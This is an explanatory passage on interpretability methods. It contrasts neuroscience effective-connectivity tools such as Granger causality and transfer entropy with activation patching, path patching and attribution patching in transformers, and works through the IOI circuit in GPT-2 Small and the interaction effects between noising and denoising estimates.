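# Measuring directed information flow in language models with effective connectivity methods

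## What is effective connectivity, and how does it apply to a language model?

Effective connectivity is the directed causal influence that one part of a nervous system has on another. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers record from many neurons or brain regions at once and want to know which ones drive which others. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) traces the idea to Gerstein and Perkel's 1969 work on the simultaneous firing of several neurons. In its early use, the term meant the simplest circuit diagram that would explain the recordings.

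Researchers who study language models have much the same question. A language model is a neural network that uses hundreds or thousands of internal parts to predict the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of those parts. A standard way to find out what a part does is activation patching, which means overwriting the part's activity and seeing how the output changes. Neuroscientists can seldom intervene so directly, and over several decades they have built other tools for inferring influence. It is not obvious that those tools have anything to offer a field that can already intervene at will.

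### Three kinds of connectivity

*Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) distinguishes three meanings of "connectivity" and credits the distinction to a 1994 paper by Karl Friston. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which in a brain means synapses and fibre tracts. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence, such as a correlation, between the activities of two parts, with no claim about what causes it. Effective connectivity is the influence of one part on another, and it always has a direction. Friston later reviewed the difference between the last two in *Functional and Effective Connectivity* (2011).

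A small example shows how much the three kinds of connectivity can differ. Three regions, A, B and C, have wires from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. A's activity is random with variance 1. B's activity is one third of A's plus independent noise with variance 1. C's activity is the sum of −1/2 times A's activity (so A inhibits C), w times B's activity, and independent noise with variance 1. The weight w is 0 when the task leaves the B-to-C wire idle and 3/2 when the task uses it.

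| Pair | State of the B-to-C wire | Structural: is there a wire? | Effective: direct influence | Functional: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | idle | yes | none | −0.14 |
| C to B | idle | no | none | −0.14 |
| A to C | in use | yes | −1/2 | 0 |

While the wire is idle, B and C are correlated although neither influences the other, because A feeds both. Neuroscientists call this common input. Once the wire is in use, A inhibits C directly and excites it through B, and the two effects cancel exactly: −1/2 + (1/3 × 3/2) = 0. A and C are then uncorrelated, even though A still influences C. Forcing A to a new value would not change C's average activity either, unless B were also held fixed. The usual definition of a direct cause includes this condition. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the philosopher James Woodward's version: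 X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or its probabilities, with every other variable held fixed.

The weights −1/2 and 3/2 come from *Spectral Dynamic Causal Modelling* (Novelli, Friston and Razi, 2023), which works through a fuller version of the example in which activity unfolds over time and a brain scanner records it. In that version too, one setting of the A-to-B connection brings the correlation between A and C to zero. Raising that connection from 0 to 1 changed all three correlations. The largest change (0.78) was between B and C, whose connection had stayed the same, while the correlation between A and B rose by only 0.51. Someone who looked for the changed connection by picking the pair whose correlation changed most would have picked the wrong pair.

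Stephan, Tittgemeyer and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* that the brain's anatomy constrains effective connectivity without determining it, since neurons can enable or disable a synaptic connection within milliseconds. A sparse set of direct influences can produce a dense set of correlations, as *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* illustrates. If one node drives a second and the second drives a third, all three become correlated, even though the first doesn't directly influence the third.

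Neuroscientists do not fully agree on what counts as effective connectivity. Two popular statistics, Granger causality and transfer entropy, measure how well one signal's past predicts another signal's future. Sporns lists them among the ways to extract effective connectivity. Friston and colleagues class them as directed functional connectivity and reserve "effective" for methods that fit an explicit model of causes, chiefly dynamic causal modelling. The stricter usage seems better for language models, because activation patching is meant to distinguish influence from prediction.

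### Inside a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers called an embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what follows as a series of additions to this vector. The running sum at each token's position is called the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice.

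The attention heads come first. Each head computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones, collects information from the streams at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say a head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next and handles one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the model's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

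Since every component only ever adds, the end state is a plain sum:

final stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

The step from the residual stream to the logits is linear, apart from a rescaling called layer normalisation, so researchers can calculate each component's direct contribution to the logits. Each component also affects the logits indirectly, because its output becomes part of the input to every later layer.

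This design makes structural connectivity uninformative in a transformer. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model much studied by interpretability researchers, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A head can read the output of any head in an earlier layer but not of heads in its own layer, so 9,504 pairs of heads have a possible connection. The weights make some of these connections strong and others negligible, and the attention pattern, which changes with the prompt, opens and closes routes between positions much as the task did for the B-to-C wire. Stephan and colleagues found that anatomical data improved their models of influence in the brain by showing which connections were likely to exist. The equivalent data for a transformer would rule out little, because nearly every forward connection exists.

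*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one activation, such as the output of the MLP in one layer, with the saved one and let the rest of the forward pass proceed. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. If neither logit changes, either the output carries no such information that matters for this answer, or another part of the model compensates for the change. The researcher repeats this for every layer or head to map where the difference between the prompts affects the answer. Parts of the model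 that only register that the text is English, or that it states a location, don't appear on the map because both prompts have those properties.

### The IOI circuit

Much of what researchers know about the strengths and failings of patching comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

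A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together roughly carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do on the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, including where it stood before |
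| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copied information to attend to the token after the first "John", and write a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
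| Name movers | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend in the same way, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name movers | Do little of this normally, but copy the name to the output when the name movers are out of action |

There are three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and eight backup name movers. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

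To check that they had found every name mover head, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, a surprisingly small drop, because backup heads compensated for the loss, some of which had behaved quite differently while the name movers were intact. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, and it is a problem for any method that judges a component by the effect of removing it.

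The IOI circuit is probably the best-known worked example in the field, but it is only a partial answer key. With every attention head outside the circuit knocked out, the model keeps 87% of its logit difference. If the model works by detecting repeats, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors, and on such sentences the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. However, Wang and colleagues searched for subsets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. They also left the MLPs untouched, though the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

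### Observing, intervening and replaying

Some of Wang and colleagues' evidence is observational. Across 500 examples, they found that the more a name mover head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in favour of that name, with a correlation above 0.81. They recorded the model's activity without intervening, and such a record cannot by itself show that any later part of the model uses the head's output. In a comparison from Millière and Buckner, someone throws block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, that person might decode the word from the ripples, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word.

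Knocking out the name movers was an intervention. In *Effective connectivity*, Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011) explain that intervening differs in kind from observing because fixing a node's activity cuts it off from everything that normally drives it. If something downstream then changes, the change cannot be due to an input that both share.

A counterfactual question is narrower still, because it concerns a single case. If the model answered "Mary" to a particular sentence, what would it have answered had head 9.9 written something else and everything that does not depend on head 9.9 stayed the same? Neuroscientists can't answer this kind of question directly for a brain, because the same trial never occurs twice, so they average over similar trials. With a transformer, a researcher can run the same sentence again and intervene only on that head's output.

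Even so, an exact answer to a counterfactual question may not tell the researcher what they wanted to know. Without the name movers, the logit difference would have been 5% lower, but this doesn't mean that they supply 5% of it in the intact model, where they have the largest direct positive effect of any heads. Knocking them out changes what the later heads do, and this change hides most of the loss, just as the route through B hid the influence of A on C.

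### What a method built for brains could add

The methods of effective connectivity were developed to cope with poor experimental conditions, such as incomplete knowledge of the brain's wiring. Sporns wrote in 2007 that only invasive tracing could demonstrate a direct connection between neurons, that brain scans of fibre tracts were too coarse to do so, and that nobody had yet comprehensively mapped the large-scale network of the human cortex.

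Recordings of brain activity are also poor. Functional MRI, the most common technique for whole human brains, tracks blood oxygen, which follows neural activity late and indirectly. Novelli and colleagues warn that two groups of people can therefore differ in their correlations because their blood vessels differ. They repeat Friston's example, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder differ from other people in heart rate variability. That difference alone could change the noise in the signal, and with it the correlations, even if the influences between regions stayed the same. Researchers can disturb a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull, but they can't set the activity of a chosen population of neurons in a healthy person to a chosen value, let alone do so for every population in turn.

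Researchers who have a language model's weights don't face these limits. They know every connection and its strength, can read every activation exactly, and can overwrite any activation with any value. The same prompt gives the same activations each time, apart from rounding differences, because the next token is chosen at random only after the forward pass ends. Outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through its maker's interface can do none of this. Neuroscientists need much of their machinery to estimate direction, hidden activity or noise. In a language model, the order of the layers gives the direction, nothing is hidden, and there is almost no noise. One could fairly conclude that these methods are useful only to people who cannot do the experiment.

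But full access has not made the models easy to understand. Millière and Buckner note that a complete mathematical description of a network would not explain its behaviour in a given context. Patching narrows the question down, but it has weaknesses that the methods from neuroscience might address. It usually tests one component at a time, so it can miss effects like those of the backup heads. Testing combinations would help, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. A statistic that measures how much information several components carry jointly, and how much each duplicates, could help researchers choose which combinations to test. Patching also mixes two runs, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Methods that only observe the model avoid this problem.

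The transfer from brain imaging to language models has begun with structural and functional connectivity, which are easier to carry over than effective connectivity. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) applies both to attention heads, measuring how strongly heads connect, how closely their activations rise and fall together while the model runs, and which heads form communities. Neither kind shows whether one head influences another. In the three-region example, the connection from B to C existed even when it was idle, and A and C were uncorrelated while A was inhibiting C. Of the three kinds, effective connectivity is the alternative to patching.

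## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching gives each component a number, which researchers usually interpret as its causal importance. The theory behind it comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect into the parts that travel by different routes. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of heart disease, partly by lowering people's weight. To find out how much of the benefit comes through weight (the mediator), a statistician would need to know how someone would fare if they exercised but kept the weight they would have had without exercise. Nobody can observe such a person, so epidemiologists rely on assumptions, but researchers can create the equivalent case in a language model by patching.

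### Noising and denoising

A patching experiment uses a clean prompt, a, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, a′, on which it doesn't. M(a) and M(a′) are the activations of a component M on the two prompts. Y(a) is the score, such as the logit difference, on the clean prompt. Y(a, M(a′)) is the score when the model runs on the clean prompt but M's activation is replaced with M(a′).

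In noising, the researcher saves M's activation from the corrupted prompt and inserts it into a run on the clean prompt. The effect is the fall in the score:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

In denoising, the researcher saves M's activation from the clean prompt and inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt. The effect is the rise in the score:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms natural indirect effect (NIE) and pure indirect effect (PIE). When Judea Pearl defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, he meant the quantity this paper calls PIE, so NIE can refer to different quantities in different papers.

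Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. Neither result implies the other. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because the behaviour fails if any one of them is corrupted. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean activation restores the answer because that activation already reflects everything before it in the clean run, while restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing.

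Both results also depend on how the two prompts differ. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 Small continue sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it completes with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the number in the prompt and gave head 5.6 the resulting input, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they used a different number instead of noise, the rate was 88.0%. They suspect that the head detects that the word before the hyphen is a number, which is true of both prompts in the second experiment. Patching with another number would therefore miss the head, which is the correct result if the question is how the model uses the number's value.

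Some researchers replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers the activation from a second prompt, on the grounds that zeros and averages take the model too far from states it could reach.

The choice of score also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to one logit can raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, but Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that it can also mislead. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, the logit difference goes from x to −x. A patch that destroys the output by making all logits equal brings the difference to 0, and so seems to recover half of the behaviour. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*,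 Zhang and Nanda (2024) found many variants of the method in use and little consensus on how to choose between them.

### One path at a time

When a researcher patches a head, the change can reach every later component, so the result doesn't show which of them use the head's output. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the IOI circuit. Their procedure measures the effect of a sender head on a receiver in four forward passes:

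1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, holding every other head at its clean output and letting the MLPs respond. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the saved input, let everything after it respond, and measure the score.

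Since the other heads' outputs are held fixed in step 3, the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLPs. Wang and colleagues first used the logits as the receiver, which led them to the name movers, and then worked backwards. A head's attention is set by comparing a query, a vector it computes at the current position, with a key from each position it can attend to. Using the name movers' queries as the receiver led to the four S-inhibition heads, and using the information those heads collect led to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

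Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream that starts as x. Written out in full, its output is

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where x₀ to x₃ are all the same input and the subscripts only mark the four paths by which it reaches the output. To test whether f₁ makes any use of what f₀ writes, a researcher puts the corrupted input in place of x₃ and leaves the other three clean. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter on those prompts.

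They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model, scoring it from 0% (no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing) to 100% (the same loss as the original model on every example). The simplest version was correct but left out most of what those heads do, and it scored 28.2%. The score rose to 73.5% when they added paths through other first-layer heads, which let the induction heads match several recent tokens instead of one, and allowed for one head's separate tendency to repeat any word that had already appeared.

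Path patching takes a lot of compute because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search for important connections by starting at the output, testing each incoming connection to see whether it matters, and then repeating the test on the components that the important connections come from.

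Activation patching can also miss redundant components. Suppose a model's output is the majority vote of five identical heads. Any three of them reproduce the output perfectly, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, so a researcher who prefers the smaller explanation will leave out the other two. A path's effect can also depend on the inputs to other paths. In the formula above, f₁ receives the sum of f₀(x₃) and x₂, so unless f₁ is linear, the effect of changing x₃ depends on x₂.

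### Gradient approximations

Even patching one component at a time takes a forward pass for each component and each pair of prompts. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them at once. It relies on the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each number in an activation changes. For noising, the estimate is

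change in score ≈ (M(a′) − M(a)) · (gradient of Y with respect to M, on the clean run)

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation used to train neural networks, supplies every gradient. Nanda's original version takes the gradient on the corrupted run, so it approximates denoising. Nanda estimates that the method reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

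The estimate assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly to the patch. On the IOI task, Nanda found that it was close to the true patching result for the outputs of single heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. Layer normalisation partly explains the poor estimates for the residual stream. It divides the stream by its own size, so a small change along the stream's current direction has no effect, and the estimate is wrongly zero for large changes in that direction too.

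Kramár and colleagues identified two kinds of component that the method misses. One kind acts through an attention weight that is already near 0 or 1, where the softmax curve is almost flat. For example, if a head's score for one of two tokens exceeds its score for the other by 6, the first token gets a weight of 0.998. If patching swaps the scores, that weight falls to 0.002, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.03. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

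In the other kind, the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component's direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect is −0.95, its total effect is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. This requires one backward pass per layer.

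These corrections make attribution patching a better approximation to patching one component at a time. They don't help with effects that appear only when several components change together, which Nanda acknowledges the method neglects. The approximation can be better than patching itself at detecting redundant heads. If later heads compensate for the loss of a head, patching it shows almost no effect, but the linear estimate may still identify it as important.

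### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the gap between the two estimates, which they call the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Rearranging the terms gives NIE = PIE + INT. Denoising measures PIE, and noising measures their sum. Interactions are familiar in epidemiology. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach infection, in which drinking alcohol raised the risk for younger people and lowered it for older ones, so no single number would describe alcohol's effect on both groups.

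The logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to compare noising and denoising show how this arises. Components A and B are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run, and the researcher patches A. An OR gate outputs 1 if either is on, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are, and an adder outputs their sum.

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, A off | Corrupted run, A on | Corrupted run | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
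|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Adder | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses A in the OR gate because B is still on, and denoising misses A in the AND gate because B is still off. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) breaks circuits down into AND gates, OR gates and adders. It shows that noising recovers all the inputs of AND gates and adders, while denoising recovers all the inputs of OR gates and adders, and it proposes running both. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) runs both and compares the resulting circuits to sort their connections by gate.

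In a transformer the part of B is played by the residual stream. Any component adds its output, h, to a stream that already carries everything else, r, including the work of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. When a researcher patches the component, h changes and r stays as it was. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call r the bypass, because it carries information about the prompt around the component. Every component has one, since every component writes to the stream. The later layers see only the sum r + h, so if Ψ is the function that turns this sum into the score,

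INT = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r + h′) + Ψ(r′ + h′)

where the primes mark values from the corrupted prompt. If Ψ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum), everything cancels and INT is 0. If Ψ squares its input, and r and h are single numbers, INT comes to 2(r − r′)(h − h′). In general, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove, it equals the change in the component, times the change in the bypass, times the average curvature of Ψ between the four runs. They checked this on six IOI heads by moving each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

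Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns noising into denoising and moves the interaction to the other estimate. The labels are arbitrary when both prompts are ordinary sentences of the same kind, so the interaction in the noising estimate is not a reason to treat denoising as the correct measure. "Pure" only means that the rest of the model is in the state the researcher chose as the baseline.

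### How large the interactions are

This matters in practice only if interactions are sometimes large. An early study of gender bias found the two estimates nearly equal, but its prompts differed by a single pronoun, so both the component and its bypass changed little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by each estimate and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

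| Task | Model | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | one word, from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | the names swap places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | the last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Medium | three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |
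| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | the last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many whose order hardly matters because they barely affect the answer. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so its low correlation may overstate the practical disagreement.

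The results for individual heads in the IOI circuit are harder to dismiss. They come from 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, and the effects are in units of logit difference.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
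| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

When measured by denoising, head 9.9 contributes more to the right answer than any other head in the model, but its measured contribution is about a ninth as large under noising. Head 9.6 does the same job, yet someone who relied on noising would conclude that it harms the task. Both heads resemble inputs to an OR gate, where either input is enough to turn on the output.

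The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads resemble inputs to an AND gate. They steer the name movers' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". In a corrupted prompt that mentions neither name, steering attention barely affects the choice between the two, so denoising misses these heads. The 26 heads with the highest PIE include only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

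Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interactions but doesn't solve this problem. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the two rankings are nearly the same, but noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. Averaging also hides large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, PIE varies from prompt to prompt by more than its average size.

### Backup heads and groups of heads

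Patching several components at once adds interactions between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two components as the effect of noising both minus the sum of their separate effects. In the greater-than task, removing the MLP in layer 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, removing the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 0.216, so each MLP matters more when the other is missing. Redundancy therefore makes the cross-interaction positive, although it made INT negative in the OR gate.

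Patching a group of heads can have a smaller effect than patching only some of them. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while replacing only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing only the circuit had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced, so by then they are pushing the model towards the wrong name.

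The figure of 1.44 also seems inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the circuit alone keeps 87% of the logit difference, a loss of only 0.46. They replaced activations outside the circuit with averages instead of activations from a single corrupted prompt, and they treated each head at each position as a separate unit. These choices evidently affect how complete a circuit appears.

Negative INT doesn't identify which backup name movers compensate when the name movers are removed. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and all four have negative INT, which explains why noising ranks them low. But three of those four (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Removing the name movers raises the effect of head 10.2, whose INT is close to zero, from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. Vaidyanathan and colleagues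 could see this only by removing the name movers as a group, as Wang and colleagues had done.

### A diagnostic or a nuisance?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against trying to remove INT from the estimates. Switching to denoising misses the heads that work only in context, and using more similar prompts hides some of the same heads. The only sure method is to test every combination, which is infeasible for a large model. They prefer to report INT as a finding in its own right. A large value indicates that a component's apparent importance depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign gives a clue to how.

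The warning seems well worth having, since it only requires running both noising and denoising, which roughly doubles the compute. The clue is less dependable. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive INT, but for opposite reasons. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the induction heads help less, while the negative name movers do about half as much harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups using other methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that measuring INT doesn't remove the need for a combinatorial search, though it may help direct one.

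### What a rival method would have to repair

- A component has no single effect size. Noising and denoising each measure its effect against one background, and they can disagree about whether it matters, or even about whether it helps. A better method would describe how the effect varies with the state of the rest of the model.
- The effects of single components don't add up to the effect of a group, and there are far too many groups to test them all.
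- The result applies only to the difference between the chosen prompts.
- A patched run may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce.
- The approximation that makes patching affordable in large models is least reliable where the model is most nonlinear, which is also where interactions arise.
- Patching shows where information travels but not what the information is. In the IOI task, Nanda notes, it shows that something about the second "John" moves to the last token in layers 7 and 8. The result would look the same if the heads sent a signal that the name is a repeat or if they sent the name itself and left later heads to notice the repetition.

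## How do Granger causality and transfer entropy infer direction from recordings?

Granger causality and transfer entropy use the order of events in a recording to infer which signals influence which others. The signals might be the electrical activity of several brain regions, measured many times a second. If X influences Y, then X's past should improve a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. Norbert Wiener proposed this idea in 1956, and Clive Granger turned it into a statistical test in the 1960s. Granger's version has two principles, that a cause comes before its effect and that it contains information about the effect that no other variable contains (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2018, *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*).

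### Two regressions

To test whether X Granger-causes Y, a researcher predicts Y twice. The restricted regression uses only Y's last p values, and the full regression adds X's last p values:

Y_t = a₁Y_{t−1} + … + a_pY_{t−p} + u_t

Y_t = a′₁Y_{t−1} + … + a′_pY_{t−p} + b₁X_{t−1} + … + b_pX_{t−p} + v_t

The errors u and v are whatever each regression fails to predict. Granger causality is the logarithm of the ratio of their variances:

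F_{X→Y} = ln( var(u) / var(v) )

If X's past doesn't improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and F is 0. To account for a third series, Z, researchers condition on it by adding its past to both regressions.

Suppose that Y_t = ½Y_{t−1} + X_{t−1} + noise, where X and the noise each have variance 1 and are independent of each other and across time steps. Y's past alone cannot predict X's contribution or the noise, so the error variance is 2. Adding X's past reduces the error variance to 1, which gives F = ln(2/1) ≈ 0.69. In the other direction, F is 0 because Y's past does not help predict X.

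### The same question in bits

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, asked how much X's past reduces the uncertainty about Y. The unit of uncertainty, or entropy, is the bit, and the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Transfer entropy is the difference between two entropies:

T_{X→Y} = H(Y_t | Y's past) − H(Y_t | Y's past and X's past)

The bar means "given". Information theorists call this difference a conditional mutual information: the information that Y_t and X's past share, given Y's past. Written with probabilities, it is the average of

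log₂ [ p(Y_t | Y's past, X's past) / p(Y_t | Y's past) ]

The definition doesn't assume that X affects Y linearly, or that the relationship has any other particular form.

Schreiber wanted transfer entropy to improve on the mutual information between Y now and X one step earlier, which ignores Y's own past. In one test, Schreiber simulated 100 chaotic elements, each influencing only the next. At one strength of influence, the elements settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was 0 because no new information was passing between them. At every strength, the transfer entropy against the true direction of influence was consistent with 0.

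Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two measures are the same for Gaussian (normally distributed) data, up to a factor of 2. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. When one entropy is subtracted from the other the constants cancel, leaving

T_{X→Y} = ½ ln( var(u) / var(v) ) = ½F_{X→Y}

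This is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. In the example above, X transfers 0.5 bits to Y at each step. Transfer entropy can therefore detect influence that the regressions miss only when the data aren't Gaussian.

### Common input

Both measures can falsely indicate that one signal influences another when a shared cause drives both. Schreiber applied transfer entropy to a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing and found more information passing from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, but warned that both could be responding to an external trigger.

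Chattopadhyay (2014), in *Causality Networks*, gives an example that shows how the mistake arises. A hidden series Z is random at every step. It reaches X after one step and Y after two:

X_t = Z_{t−1} + noise

Y_t = Z_{t−2} + noise

If Z and both noises have variance 1, Y's own past doesn't help predict it, and the error variance is 2. But X's last value contains Z_{t−2}, which is about to reach Y, so including it reduces the error variance to 1.5. Transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 0.21 bits, although X has no influence on Y. The false influence disappears if the researcher records Z and includes its last two values, but including only the latest value leaves the transfer entropy at 0.21 bits.

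Larger networks produce more false influences. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without conditioning finds many nonexistent links. Conditioning on the right series removes them. Conditioning also separates direct from indirect influence. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, transfer entropy from X to Y is positive until the researcher conditions on Z. When the common cause is a stimulus the experimenter controls, its values are known, so *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) adds them to the regressions as an external input.

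A hidden cause is harder to deal with. Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence of latent common inputs*, offers a remedy for the case in which the hidden input reaches X before it reaches Y:

1. Predict X from its own past and save the errors.
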